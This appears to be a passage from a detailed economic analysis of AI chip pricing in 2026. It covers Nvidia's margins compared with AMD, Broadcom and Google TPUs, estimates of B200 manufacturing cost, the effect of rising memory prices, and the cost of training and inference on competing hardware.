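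Nvidia's accounts already include most of the costs it could say a successful chip has to cover beyond its own design. US accounting rules generally make companies deduct research spending when it happens, so the $9.2 billion covers what Nvidia spent that quarter on failed projects, future chips and the software engineers who write the updates customers expect for years.

Risk is harder to account for, because investors who paid for CUDA in its early years had no guarantee that it would make money. Suppose two out of three projects on Blackwell's scale fail, so the revenue from each success has to cover the cost of three. Suppose also that Nvidia spends the money three years before the chips sell, and investors want a 15% annual return. The development cost then rises to between $9,100 and $10,100 a chip. Adding the estimated manufacturing cost of $6,400 gives a price of about $16,000, still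 less than half of $35,000.

Past spending doesn't close the gap either. Nvidia's operating expenses for fiscal years 2019 through 2025 total about $59 billion, less than its operating profit in the latest quarter alone. But a successful company's accounts leave out what investors lost on its failed competitors, and someone deciding in 2010 whether to fund a chip company would have had to consider those losses too.

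Research costs probably protect Nvidia's margin more than they reduce it. A $10 billion development program costs $2,000 a chip for a company that sells 5 million chips, but $20,000 a chip for a rival that sells 500,000. The rival would have to charge nearly as much as Nvidia to break even.

Nvidia could afford to keep up its research at much lower prices. At half of today's prices, with the same sales volume and costs, it would still have made an operating profit of $19.6 billion in the quarter after paying for all its research. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same three months, three times its operating expenses, though part of that went on buying back shares to offset those it gives to employees. Nvidia might still choose to do less research if prices fell, since a new chip that earns less is less worth developing.

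### AMD and Broadcom

AMD and Broadcom are the most useful comparisons, though both have large businesses outside AI. Their latest quarters also end at different times.

| Company and quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin | Closest figures for the AI business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | 75% | 67% | Data centers bring in 93% of revenue |
| Broadcom, to August 2, 2026 | $29.6 billion | 69% | 54% | All chips: 67% gross, 61% operating |
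| AMD, July–September 2026 | $13.4 billion | 54% | 21% | Data-center products: 34% operating |

The figures for AMD's margins come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that data-center products brought in $8.5 billion, or 64% of AMD's revenue. That figure includes EPYC server processors as well as Instinct accelerators, so outsiders can't work out what AMD earns on accelerators alone. The 34% operating margin is also overstated, because AMD doesn't charge its divisions for some company-wide costs. Its three divisions together report about $1.1 billion more operating profit than the whole company does.

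Research spending explains AMD's gross margin much better than Nvidia's. AMD spent about 27% of its revenue on research, sales and administration, compared with 8% at Nvidia. The AMD figure is the company's own adjusted one, which leaves out stock awards and acquisition costs. AMD needs a gross margin of 54% to earn an operating margin of 21%. If Nvidia had AMD's gross margin and Nvidia's costs stayed the same, its prices would be 45% lower.

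AMD's profits also improve as it sells more. Its operating margin was only 11% in 2025, according to AMD (2026). If its accelerator sales keep growing, it should be able to afford lower prices, though it may keep the profit instead.

Broadcom's accounts show what a design partner earns. The company works with Google on TPUs and with OpenAI on a chip called Jalapeño. It also owns the software company VMware, so its overall margins are a poor guide to what it earns on chips. Broadcom (2026) reported figures that imply a gross margin of 69% under standard US accounting rules and 75% by its own adjusted measure. Most of the gap comes from the declining book value of technology it acquired with other companies, which is not a cost of making new chips.

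Broadcom reports a separate gross margin for its chip division. In the earnings call transcribed in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, the chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, first gave this margin as 76% and later corrected it to 67%. The correction fits the other figures, because with software at 94%, only a chip margin of 67% produces the company's total of 75%.

AI products bring in about 80% of the revenue of Broadcom's chip division. Custom accelerators account for 73% of that AI revenue, and networking accounts for most of the rest. Thuener said that custom accelerators lower Broadcom's gross margin, partly because they contain more and more memory.

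Her forecast for the following quarter allows a rough estimate of the margin on AI products. Broadcom expected revenue to rise by $5.2 billion, almost all of it from AI, and its adjusted gross margin to fall from 75% to 73%. If margins on existing sales stay the same, the additional revenue has a gross margin of about 62%. Rounding could change that estimate by three or four percentage points, and if higher memory costs reduce the margin on existing products, the margin on the new sales would be above 62%. Still, the estimate is close to the margin of about 65% that Huang claims custom chip suppliers have.

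Broadcom's margin is hard to explain by research spending, because its chip division's operating expenses are only 6% of revenue. The margin is also evidence against attributing high chip margins mainly to CUDA, because Broadcom's customers, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, write software for their own chips and still accept a large markup. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says customers value its ability to design and deliver complicated chips quickly. Few firms can do that, which gives Broadcom some market power. It has also secured advanced manufacturing capacity and memory that a new design partner might struggle to get.

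### Market shares

The usual claim is that Nvidia has 80–90% of the AI chip market. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators at about 90% but doesn't define that market. Xing gives Nvidia over 80% of the market for high-end AI chips.

The companies' accounts suggest how such estimates can differ. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, and AMD's was $8.5 billion (also reported in Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Nvidia's share of the combined revenue is 93%, or 81% if Broadcom's $16.7 billion from AI products is included. These totals include networking and server processors as well as accelerators, but leave out Chinese vendors and the other design partners, whose sales would lower Nvidia's share further.

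Nvidia's share of revenue is larger than its share of hardware, because it charges more and sells more of the complete system. On Broadcom's earnings call, the analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated that the company's forecasts imply $11–12 billion of revenue per gigawatt of data centers using its chips, and said that a competitor had suggested about $40 billion. If each company supplied half of new data center capacity at those prices, the competitor would receive 78% of their combined revenue.

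Assuming the competitor is Nvidia, these figures imply that sales in the latest quarter came to about 2.7 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware and 1.5 gigawatts of Broadcom's. That gives Nvidia 65% of the two companies' combined gigawatts, compared with 87% of their revenue. The real gap between those shares is probably smaller, because Tan replied that some of the data centers in Rasgon's calculation might not be ready in time, so Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would be higher. If Broadcom's revenue were $20 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's share of the gigawatts would be about 76%.

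The best definition depends on the question. A measure of who controls the world's supply of AI computation has to include custom chips. But many custom chips are unavailable to a developer that wants to buy chips and install them in its own building. This is starting to change, as Google now lets some customers use TPUs outside its own data centers. A follower that rents has more choice, because Google and Amazon both rent out their chips.

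Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no sales of data-center processors to China. A Chinese follower may therefore have to rely on domestic chips, and Nvidia's share of the world market is of little use in predicting the prices that follower will pay.

Market shares could also change quickly. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to rise from $58 billion in fiscal 2026 to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. But Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in the past year, so Broadcom could meet these forecasts without gaining much market share.

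### What a company-wide margin hides

Nvidia doesn't publish how many accelerators it sells, and it sells many of them as part of whole racks, so its revenue isn't enough to calculate the price of a chip. Its overall gross margin isn't enough to calculate the margin on accelerators either. If accelerators bring in 78% of revenue at a gross margin of 82%, and everything else has a margin of 50%, the overall margin is 75%, about what Nvidia reports. The overall margin would also be 75% if accelerators and everything else both had margins of 75%.

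The difference affects the price of training. At an 82% margin, a $35,000 chip costs $6,300 to make, and at 75% it costs $8,750. At the higher margin, competition could lower the chip's price more, but there would be less to save on the rest of the system.

The accounts also combine changes in price with changes in what Nvidia sells. Between the October quarters of 2025 and 2026, its direct costs rose by about $14 billion and its revenue by $59 billion, so revenue rose by roughly $4 for every additional dollar of cost. Nvidia may have sold more chips at the same markup, added its usual markup to higher memory costs, or sold newer and more expensive products.

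The accounts also can't show how much of the margin comes from scarcity. In November 2025 Huang said cloud GPUs were sold out, yet Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter that had just ended, slightly lower than a year earlier. If Nvidia were charging whatever the shortage allowed, one might expect its margin to rise as demand grew. The steady margin fits Huang's claim that the company doesn't raise quoted prices when chips are short. But a new generation of chips often costs more to make at first, and that extra cost could have hidden a price increase.

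Broadcom's statements about scarcity are also mixed. Tan said on the call that demand exceeded its 2027 forecast and that the company was working to increase supply. He also said that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips but wondered whether customers could install them in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). If a lack of buildings and power is limiting sales, making more chips won't help much, and buyers will pay extra for chips that do the most work per watt.

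## Estimates of what a chip costs to make

Nvidia doesn't publish production costs for individual chips, so outsiders estimate them by pricing the parts. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* does this for the B200 module, excluding research, software, networking and the rest of the server.

### Adding up the parts of a B200

TSMC makes the processor dies on round silicon wafers 12 inches across. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that each die measures about 800 square millimeters. By the usual geometric formula, about 64 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Some will have defects, and Epoch AI puts the share that work (the die yield) between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. At 60%:

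- Working dies per wafer = 64 × 0.6 ≈ 38
- Cost of two dies = 2 × $17,000 / 38 ≈ $890

At a yield of 40% the pair would cost about $1,330, and at 70% about $760.

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) most likely costs $15 a gigabyte, within a range of $14 to $17, so the B200's 192 gigabytes would cost about $2,900. Memory makers negotiate HBM prices with each customer, so the price Nvidia pays could be quite different.

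For packaging, Epoch AI had no price per chip to start from, so it worked down from TSMC's revenue:

- Nvidia's packaging bill = TSMC's advanced packaging revenue × share from CoWoS × Nvidia's share of CoWoS
- Packaging cost per chip = Nvidia's packaging bill / Blackwell chips shipped

CoWoS is TSMC's process for joining processors and memory. Epoch AI assumes that CoWoS brings in 70–85% of advanced packaging revenue, that Nvidia uses 63–70% of CoWoS capacity, and that Nvidia ships 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. It also adjusts for the unusual size and complexity of Nvidia's packages, which could make the company's share of CoWoS revenue up to 1.3 times its share of capacity, and for Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the chip that costs 25–40% more to package than the B200.

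The result is about $1,100 a chip. This is probably the weakest step, because it relies on several shares that neither company publishes. If the same packaging bill covered 4 million chips, packaging would cost about $1,300 a chip.

Failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of each working chip. Epoch AI divides the cost of the dies and memory by the share of packages that pass testing, which it puts between 65% and 95%. If 80% pass, $3,800 of dies and memory becomes $4,750 per working chip. Epoch AI estimates the loss at $420 to $1,700, which corresponds to pass rates of roughly 90% and 69%. The packaging cost needs no such correction because it is already divided by the number of good chips.

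That leaves about $500 for power-delivery parts, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

Epoch AI combines the steps in a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, adds up the cost of a chip and repeats this many times. This gives a range of totals as well as a central estimate. The simulation draws die yield and memory price from triangular distributions, in which the probability falls in a straight line from the most likely value to zero at each end of the range.

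A simulation like this includes only the uncertainty its designers put into it. The wafer price, for instance, is always $17,000. An error there wouldn't matter much, as a 10% increase would add only about $110 to the chip's cost. The memory price matters more, because each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $240 at an 80% pass rate.

At a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000, a cost of $6,400 implies a gross margin of 79–84% on the chip. The estimate could be quite far off and the margin would still be high. If the cost were 37% higher, for example, the margin on a $35,000 chip would be 75%.

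### Why Nvidia's overall margin is lower

Nvidia's overall gross margin was about 73% when Epoch AI made its estimate, several points below the margin Epoch AI calculated for the chip. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the larger assemblies that bring in most Blackwell revenue, because the other components in them probably have lower margins.

The gap may also exist because large customers pay less than the $30,000 to $40,000 given in public reports. At a price of $25,000, a chip that costs $6,400 to make has a margin of 74%, which would almost eliminate the gap.

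A rough calculation for a whole rack suggests that Epoch AI's explanation doesn't require implausible numbers. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said the company takes in about $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell data centers. Dividing Epoch AI's $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site by Rasgon's $5.9 million for a 72-chip rack and its share of the building gives about 6,440 racks, so Nvidia would receive $3.9 million per rack. Rasgon's GPU share implies that $2.3 million of this is for the chips, and Nvidia's company-wide margin of 75% gives the total cost. The middle row of the table is the remainder.

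| Per 72-chip Blackwell rack | Nvidia's revenue | Nvidia's direct cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, at $6,400 each to make | $2.30 million | $0.46 million | 80% |
| Everything else Nvidia supplies, including networking | $1.58 million | $0.51 million | 68% |
| Total | $3.88 million | $0.97 million | 75% |

A 68% margin on everything else is high but believable for Nvidia. It is the least reliable number in the table because any error in the other rows affects it.

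### Chips, racks and the next generation

In this calculation, Nvidia's hardware costs about $13,500 per GPU to produce, more than twice the cost of the GPU itself. Two estimates of "what a Blackwell costs" can therefore differ by a factor of two and still be consistent, if one covers only the chip and the other covers a share of the rack.

The problem is worse for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which Nvidia began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio that will house hardware for OpenAI. Nvidia expects each generation installed there to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. The campus won't open until fiscal 2029 at the earliest, so its first chips may be newer than Vera Rubin. But Huang's figure for Vera Rubin, $40 billion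 per gigawatt, gives $170 billion for a site of that size, within the expected range.

At a gross margin of 72.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast for next year, the goods behind $170 billion of sales would cost about $47 billion to produce, or $31,000 per GPU.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| B200, from the price of its parts (Epoch AI) | One chip module | $6,400 |
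| Blackwell, from revenue per gigawatt | All Nvidia hardware in a rack and its network | $970,000 per rack, or $13,500 per GPU |
| Vera Rubin, from revenue per gigawatt | All Nvidia hardware in the data center | $31,000 per GPU |

These figures don't show that a Rubin chip costs five times as much to make as a B200. Even the increase from $13,500 to $31,000 combines several changes. Memory has become more expensive, each GPU uses more power and therefore a larger share of the gigawatt, and Nvidia now supplies more of the surrounding equipment. Huang said a gigawatt of data center with Vera Rubin costs about $60 billion in total, which would make Nvidia's share two thirds.

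### The suppliers' profit inside the cost

The suppliers' accounts give a rough idea of how much of the $6,400 is their profit. For the last quarter of 2025, TSMC reported an operating margin of 54% and SK hynix one of 58%. Samsung's chip division, which also makes processors for other firms, earned 37%, and Micron earned 45% in its quarter to November. Memory prices have risen a great deal since then. The $6,400 would also be higher at current prices, so margins from late 2025 are a better match for Epoch AI's assumption of $15 a gigabyte.

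The table applies those margins to the B200. For memory, it uses Samsung's and SK hynix's margins as the two ends of the range. It splits the $1,000 lost in failed packages between memory and dies according to their cost, and assumes a 10% margin on the remaining parts.

| Part | Cost to Nvidia, including failed packages | Assumed operating margin | Suppliers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $3,660 | 37–58% | $1,350–2,120 |
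| Processor dies | $1,140 | 54% | $620 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 54% | $590 |
| Other parts | $500 | 10% | $50 |
| Total | $6,400 | | $2,610–3,380 |

By this estimate, 41–53% of the manufacturing cost is suppliers' profit. The main assumption is that each company earns its average margin on the parts it sells to Nvidia, but HBM could easily be more or less profitable than a memory maker's other products. If TSMC earns only half its usual margin on packaging, the total falls by about $300.

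After this profit is subtracted, only $3,000 to $3,800 of a $35,000 chip's price pays for materials, wages, electricity, factory equipment and the suppliers' research. That amount still includes some profit for the companies that sell TSMC its machines.

But the suppliers need some return on their factories. Suppose TSMC and the memory makers earned an operating margin of 20% instead. The B200 would then cost Nvidia $3,700 to $4,700, a saving of $1,700 to $2,700. If Nvidia passed on exactly that amount, a $35,000 chip would be 5–8% cheaper, and a training run would cost its owner 2–3% less, using Cottier and colleagues' cost shares. (The saving could be larger when factories have spare capacity, because of double marginalization.)

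At late-2025 prices, most of the room to make chips cheaper was in Nvidia's own margin. That has become less true as memory makers have raised their prices. If a memory maker with a 58% margin doubles its price and its costs don't change, its margin rises to 79%, about the same as Nvidia's on a B200.

### The 2026 rise in memory prices

In November 2025 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that input costs were rising but that the company was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). The margin stayed there for a while, at 74.9% in the quarter to April 2026 and 75.0% in the quarter to July.

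In August, four days after Ford and King reported the planned price increases, Kress lowered NVIDIA's margin forecast on the company's earnings call. She called conditions in the memory market extreme and said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further next year. She forecast that gross margin would be 74% in the October quarter, reach a low of 71–72% in the January quarter, and then be 72–73% in fiscal 2028, once price increases took effect in that year's first quarter.

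The timing explains much of the dip. Fiscal 2028 starts around the beginning of February 2027, so Nvidia pays more for memory for several months before most customers pay more for its products.

Nvidia's margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, higher than forecast, which 财联社 attributes to a more profitable mix of products. But in November Nvidia forecast 71–72% for the current quarter, as TechPowerUp reported, and 72–73% for the following year. Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned on November 12, said the current quarter would be the low point.

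### How the margin can fall while profit per chip rises

When a seller raises its price by the same dollar amount as its costs, it earns the same profit on a higher price, so its gross margin falls. If the price of HBM doubled from about $15 to $30 a gigabyte, the cost of making a B200 would rise by $3,660, to $10,060. If Nvidia then raised the price from $35,000 to $38,660, it would still make $28,600 on each chip, but its margin would drop from 82% to 74%. To keep the margin at 82%, it would have to charge about $55,000.

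The same arithmetic applies to Nvidia's forecasts. The table follows a typical Nvidia product that sold for $100 in the July quarter. The second row assumes that its price hasn't changed yet, and the others show what could happen next.

| | Price | Direct cost | Profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July quarter | $100.0 | $25.0 | $75.0 | 75.0% |
| Current quarter, before the price increase | $100.0 | $28.5 | $71.5 | 71.5% |
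| Price rises by the same amount as cost | $103.5 | $28.5 | $75.0 | 72.5% |
| Price rises 15%, margin as forecast for fiscal 2028 | $115.0 | $31.6 | $83.4 | 72.5% |
| Price rises 15%, no further increase in cost | $115.0 | $28.5 | $86.5 | 75.2% |

At a margin of 72.5%, Nvidia makes more money per unit than it did in July if its price rises by more than about 3.4%. With a 15% increase, its profit per unit is 11% higher, even though its margin is 2.5 percentage points lower. The fourth row also fits Kress's warning about next year, because the direct cost has to rise by another 11% to bring the margin down to 72.5%.

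The table shows what Nvidia's forecasts would mean for a product that stayed the same. But Nvidia is replacing Blackwell with Vera Rubin, and a new generation can have a different margin for reasons unrelated to memory.

Nvidia's total gross profit follows a similar pattern. At the midpoint of its forecasts, the company would make a gross profit of $93.0 billion in the current 14-week quarter, or $6.64 billion a week. Based on its published results, it made $6.66 billion a week in the previous quarter. Weekly sales would grow by 4%, but practically all of the extra revenue would go toward higher direct costs.

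In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%. At a gross margin of 72.5%, that would increase its gross profit by about 72%.

Investors seem to have understood that Nvidia would make more gross profit with a lower margin on much higher sales. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called the lower margin forecast the only blemish in the August results. Morningstar had expected about $570 billion of revenue in fiscal 2028 and now thought Nvidia's forecast implied close to $700 billion. A 75% margin on the old figure would produce $428 billion of gross profit, while a 72.5% margin on the new one would produce $508 billion.

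### Who can raise prices

The memory makers clearly can raise prices, even for Nvidia. It is an enormous customer with long relationships with all three major suppliers, but it still had to accept unexpected price increases. It also agreed to buy far more, and its supply commitments grew from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory. Until Nvidia's own price increases take effect, much of the extra money going to the memory makers comes out of its profit. Economic theory predicts this when a powerful supplier sells during a shortage.

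But Nvidia's customers are about to pay for a large part of the cost increase, and possibly more than all of it. In the table, a 15% price increase brings in $15.00 to cover $6.60 of additional cost, a pass-through of about 230%. The pass-through would be about 130% with a 5% price increase and 100% with a 3.4% increase.

The true average is hard to determine. Ford and King's report covered servers for some of the largest customers, and servers contain ordinary memory that the server builder may buy itself. On the August call, Rasgon asked how much of Nvidia's higher revenue forecast came from pricing, and Huang didn't give a number. A pass-through above 100% looks likely if 15% increases are at all common, but calculating a precise figure would require prices for the same product before and after.

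Nvidia can pass on higher costs while factories are full, which suggests that it had been charging less than the shortage allowed. Rental prices also suggest this. Kress said in November that some customers had renewed multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, at up to twice the original price, and that rental prices for the B300 had risen by over 60% since its launch. Cloud companies were evidently keeping much of the scarcity rent, and Nvidia recovers some of it by raising its prices.

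The episode is an imperfect test of pass-through because the AI boom caused much of the memory shortage, as Kress explained, and also increased demand for Nvidia's chips. In August, customers' plans implied that Nvidia's sales could double next year, while its supplies allowed growth of only about 70%. Nvidia might have raised its prices then even if memory had stayed cheap.

Custom chips also use HBM, so the shortage makes these alternatives to Nvidia more expensive too, which makes it easier for Nvidia to charge more. An increase in Nvidia's costs alone would be a harder test of its market power. Kress said she was confident in Nvidia's pricing but did not rule out adjusting it as competition changes.

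According to Nvidia, high memory and system prices held back consumer PC sales in the July quarter, while its data-center revenue grew 18% from the previous quarter. AI companies have so far kept buying at higher prices, which gives memory makers and Nvidia room to raise prices.

If only accelerators become 15% more expensive, a follower buying hardware in 2027 will pay about 7% more for a training run's hardware and energy, based on Cottier and colleagues' cost shares. If the increase applies to the whole server, as Nvidia's customers reportedly heard, the run will cost about 11% more.

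## Comparisons of Nvidia's prices with those of rival chips

How much Nvidia can charge depends on the alternatives available to its customers. Google's TPUs are the most useful comparison, because Google now supplies them to outside customers and analysts have estimated what they cost to own. By those estimates, an hour on a TPU costs 30–44% less than an hour on a comparable Nvidia chip. But a customer saves that much only if its software runs about as well on the TPU, and most customers wrote their software for Nvidia's chips.

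### How an ownership comparison works

Chips differ in speed and in how much other equipment they need, so purchase prices alone don't show which is cheaper. Analysts compare the cost of useful computation instead:

- Cost per chip-hour = (hardware price × yearly capital charge + yearly hosting, power and operations) / 8,760
- Cost of useful computation = cost per chip-hour / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

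The capital charge covers financing and the hardware's loss of value.

For a Blackwell GPU in a 72-chip rack, Huang's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt implies that Nvidia receives about $54,000 for the chip and its share of the rack and network. At Epoch AI's capital charge of 24% a year, that comes to $1.48 an hour. In the keynote transcribed by NVIDIA (2026), Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt site without computers at about $40 billion over 15 years. Divided among roughly 464,000 GPUs, this adds $0.66 an hour, for a total of $2.14 per GPU.

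A TPU in a finished rack cost Anthropic an estimated $25,000 in 2025. If it costs as much to house and power as the Nvidia chip, its total cost is $1.34 an hour, 37% less than the Nvidia chip's.

### What TPUs cost Google and Anthropic

In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) use a more detailed model from SemiAnalysis to compare Nvidia's chips with Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU. (This is Dylan Patel, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) They estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google about 44% less to own than a chip in a GB200 server, which combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs. Ironwood's peak speed and memory bandwidth are about 10% lower. Outside customers also pay Google a margin, so they save up to about 30% compared with the GB200, or 41% compared with its more expensive successor, the GB300.

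Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays Google $1.60 per TPU-hour. Their percentages imply that the GB200 costs about $2.29 an hour and that the TPU costs Google about $1.28. Google therefore keeps $0.32 of the $1.01 difference, and Anthropic saves the other $0.69. Google can do well without matching Nvidia's margin because it can charge much more than its costs and still be the cheaper supplier.

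Anthropic is also an unusually good customer. It orders in huge volumes and gives Google useful feedback on its hardware and software, and Patel and colleagues say its price is toward the low end of what they have heard. They estimate the terms of its order for one million TPUs as follows:

| | Number of TPUs | Estimated value | Per TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from Broadcom in finished racks | 400,000 | $10 billion | $25,000 |
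| Rented from Google | 600,000 | $42 billion | $70,000 |

At $1.60 an hour, $70,000 pays for almost exactly five years of rent. The rent is so much higher than the purchase price because it also covers the building, power, operations and Google's profit.

Judging by a later deal, $25,000 per TPU is probably too low for a buyer today. Epoch AI reports that investors lent $34.5 billion to finance more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Anthropic's original million TPUs also needed more than a gigawatt, and at $25,000 each they would have cost $25 billion. The comparison is rough because the later systems may use newer chips and more expensive memory, and the loan may cover more than the racks.

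Financing also adds to the price. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a separate $42 billion of notes that fund Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash as it falls due. At that rate, a dollar of rent deferred for five years becomes a debt of $1.54.

### What the design partner adds

Broadcom has helped develop TPUs since 2016, according to heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*. Broadcom's accounts suggest a gross margin of between 62% and 67% on this kind of work. At a 65% margin, a custom chip that cost $6,400 to make, the same as the B200, would sell for $18,300, so the design partner would add $11,900. If the partner passed on the memory at cost and took its margin only on the rest, the chip would sell for about $11,500. The actual price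 would probably be between these two figures, since Broadcom says memory lowers its margin on custom accelerators.

At the margins Huang gave, a custom chip is only 14% cheaper than Nvidia's. But Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system, including ordinary processors, switches, network cards and cables, while Broadcom earns a high margin mainly on the chip.

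By the earlier estimates for a Blackwell rack, Nvidia's hardware costs about $13,500 per GPU to produce, including $6,400 for the GPU itself. Suppose a custom system costs the same to make, the design partner earns a 65% margin on the chip, and other suppliers earn 20% on everything else. The system would sell for $27,200 per chip ($18,300 for the chip and $8,900 for the rest), about half of Nvidia's $54,000. That is close to the estimated $25,000 for a TPU, although the match is partly luck because the two systems contain different parts.

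Neither price includes what Google spends on its own chip designers. Google can spread that cost over millions of TPUs, but a company that needs 50,000 chips can't.

### How utilization can reverse the ranking

Patel and colleagues assume that a GB300 reaches 30% of its peak speed in training, and they believe Anthropic can reach 40% on TPUs. The table uses their estimates to show how the cost of useful computation depends on the TPU's utilization, with the cost on a GB300 at 30% utilization set to 100.

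| TPU utilization | Google's own TPUs | TPUs rented at $1.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 152 | 192 |
| 15% | 101 | 128 |
| 19% | 80 | 101 |
| 30% | 51 | 64 |
| 40% | 38 | 48 |

If Anthropic reaches 40% utilization on TPUs, its computation costs 52% less than on a GB300 at 30%. If both chips reach 30%, the saving is only 36%, so almost a third of the advantage comes from assuming that Anthropic uses TPUs more efficiently.

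Anthropic may be able to run TPUs closer to their advertised speed than is usual for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and AMD calculate their advertised peaks from clock speeds that the chips can't sustain without drawing too much power. Even in tests designed to get the most out of the hardware, Blackwell reached only between 70 and 80 percent of its advertised speed. Google used most of its TPUs itself, so it had less reason to exaggerate their speed. Anthropic also employs former Google engineers who know the TPU's software well.

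However, the 30% assumed for Nvidia may be too low. Litowitz and colleagues cite 45–55% for GPU clusters. If the GB300 reached 50%, its cost in the table would fall from 100 to 60, and a rented TPU would have to reach 32% to match that cost. At 30%, the TPU would be 7% more expensive than the Nvidia chip. At 15%, which is possible for a team new to TPUs, it would be more than twice as expensive.

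### The September 2026 inference tests

In April 2026 Huang complained to Dwarkesh Patel that neither TPUs nor Amazon's Trainium chips had appeared in SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. Ironwood results followed in September, when *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the TPU with Nvidia's B200 and newer B300. All three chips ran Qwen3.5, a large open-weight model, at 8-bit precision. These tests measure inference (running a finished model), not training.

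The table shows what it costs a customer that owns the chips to process a million tokens, or fragments of words. The figures in the first row follow from the published speeds and relative costs.

| Condition | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user gets 20 tokens a second | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Each user gets 100 tokens a second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Median response takes 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

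At 20 tokens a second, Ironwood processed 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Almost all of this advantage comes from its lower price. The results imply that Ironwood costs its owner about $1.21 an hour, compared with $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300. It processed only 5% more tokens per chip than either Nvidia chip, and under most other conditions it was slower than they were.

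Nvidia came out ahead in several cases:

- The B200 was cheaper when the median response took about 30 seconds.
- Nvidia's chips can calculate at 4-bit precision, which is faster but costs some quality. Ironwood can't do this natively, so Nvidia leads there.
- GB300 racks did about 30% more work per dollar at medium response times when they used separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers. The public software for TPUs wasn't yet ready to do the same.

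At the setting where Ironwood had its largest cost advantage, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 seconds on the B300.

These tests may favor the TPU, because Google chose the model and its engineers helped adapt the software, which took hundreds of hours. But Nvidia's software has had years of such work, so TPUs may have more room to improve.

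The results are of little use for judging training. Writing an answer one token at a time depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory, while training depends more on arithmetic speed and on how well thousands of chips work together. The lower hourly cost of a TPU applies to both, but the speed comparison applies only to writing answers.

### AMD, Trainium and newer custom chips

A buyer can't judge AMD's accelerators by their advertised speed. In the tests Patel and colleagues describe, AMD's MI300 series sustained 50% to 70% of its advertised peak. AMD's current chips are newer and may do better.

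A moderately slower chip can need a large discount to compete. Suppose an AMD chip sustains 60% of its peak speed, an Nvidia chip sustains 75% of the same peak, and each costs $30,000 to house, connect and run for four years. If the Nvidia chip sells for $35,000, its total cost is $65,000. The AMD chip does 20% less work, so its total cost has to be 20% lower, or $52,000, to match Nvidia's cost per unit of work. That leaves $22,000 for the chip, a discount of 37%. Part of Nvidia's high margin may therefore reflect a better product, since a rival with the same manufacturing cost would have to accept a much lower margin.

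Amazon says Trainium has a 40% advantage, and Huang has challenged it to prove this in public tests. The saving depends on what the 40% measures. If Trainium does 40% more work per dollar, the same work costs 29% less, not 40% less. Customers get that saving only if Trainium has the same advantage on their own models.

Anthropic's spending suggests that Trainium is at least competitive for a very large customer. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes an agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports minimum commitments of $110.0 billion to Amazon, $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. But Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic early on, so its choice of chips may not reflect price alone. Huang calls Anthropic "a unique instance,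 not a trend" and credits it with all the growth in TPUs and Trainium.

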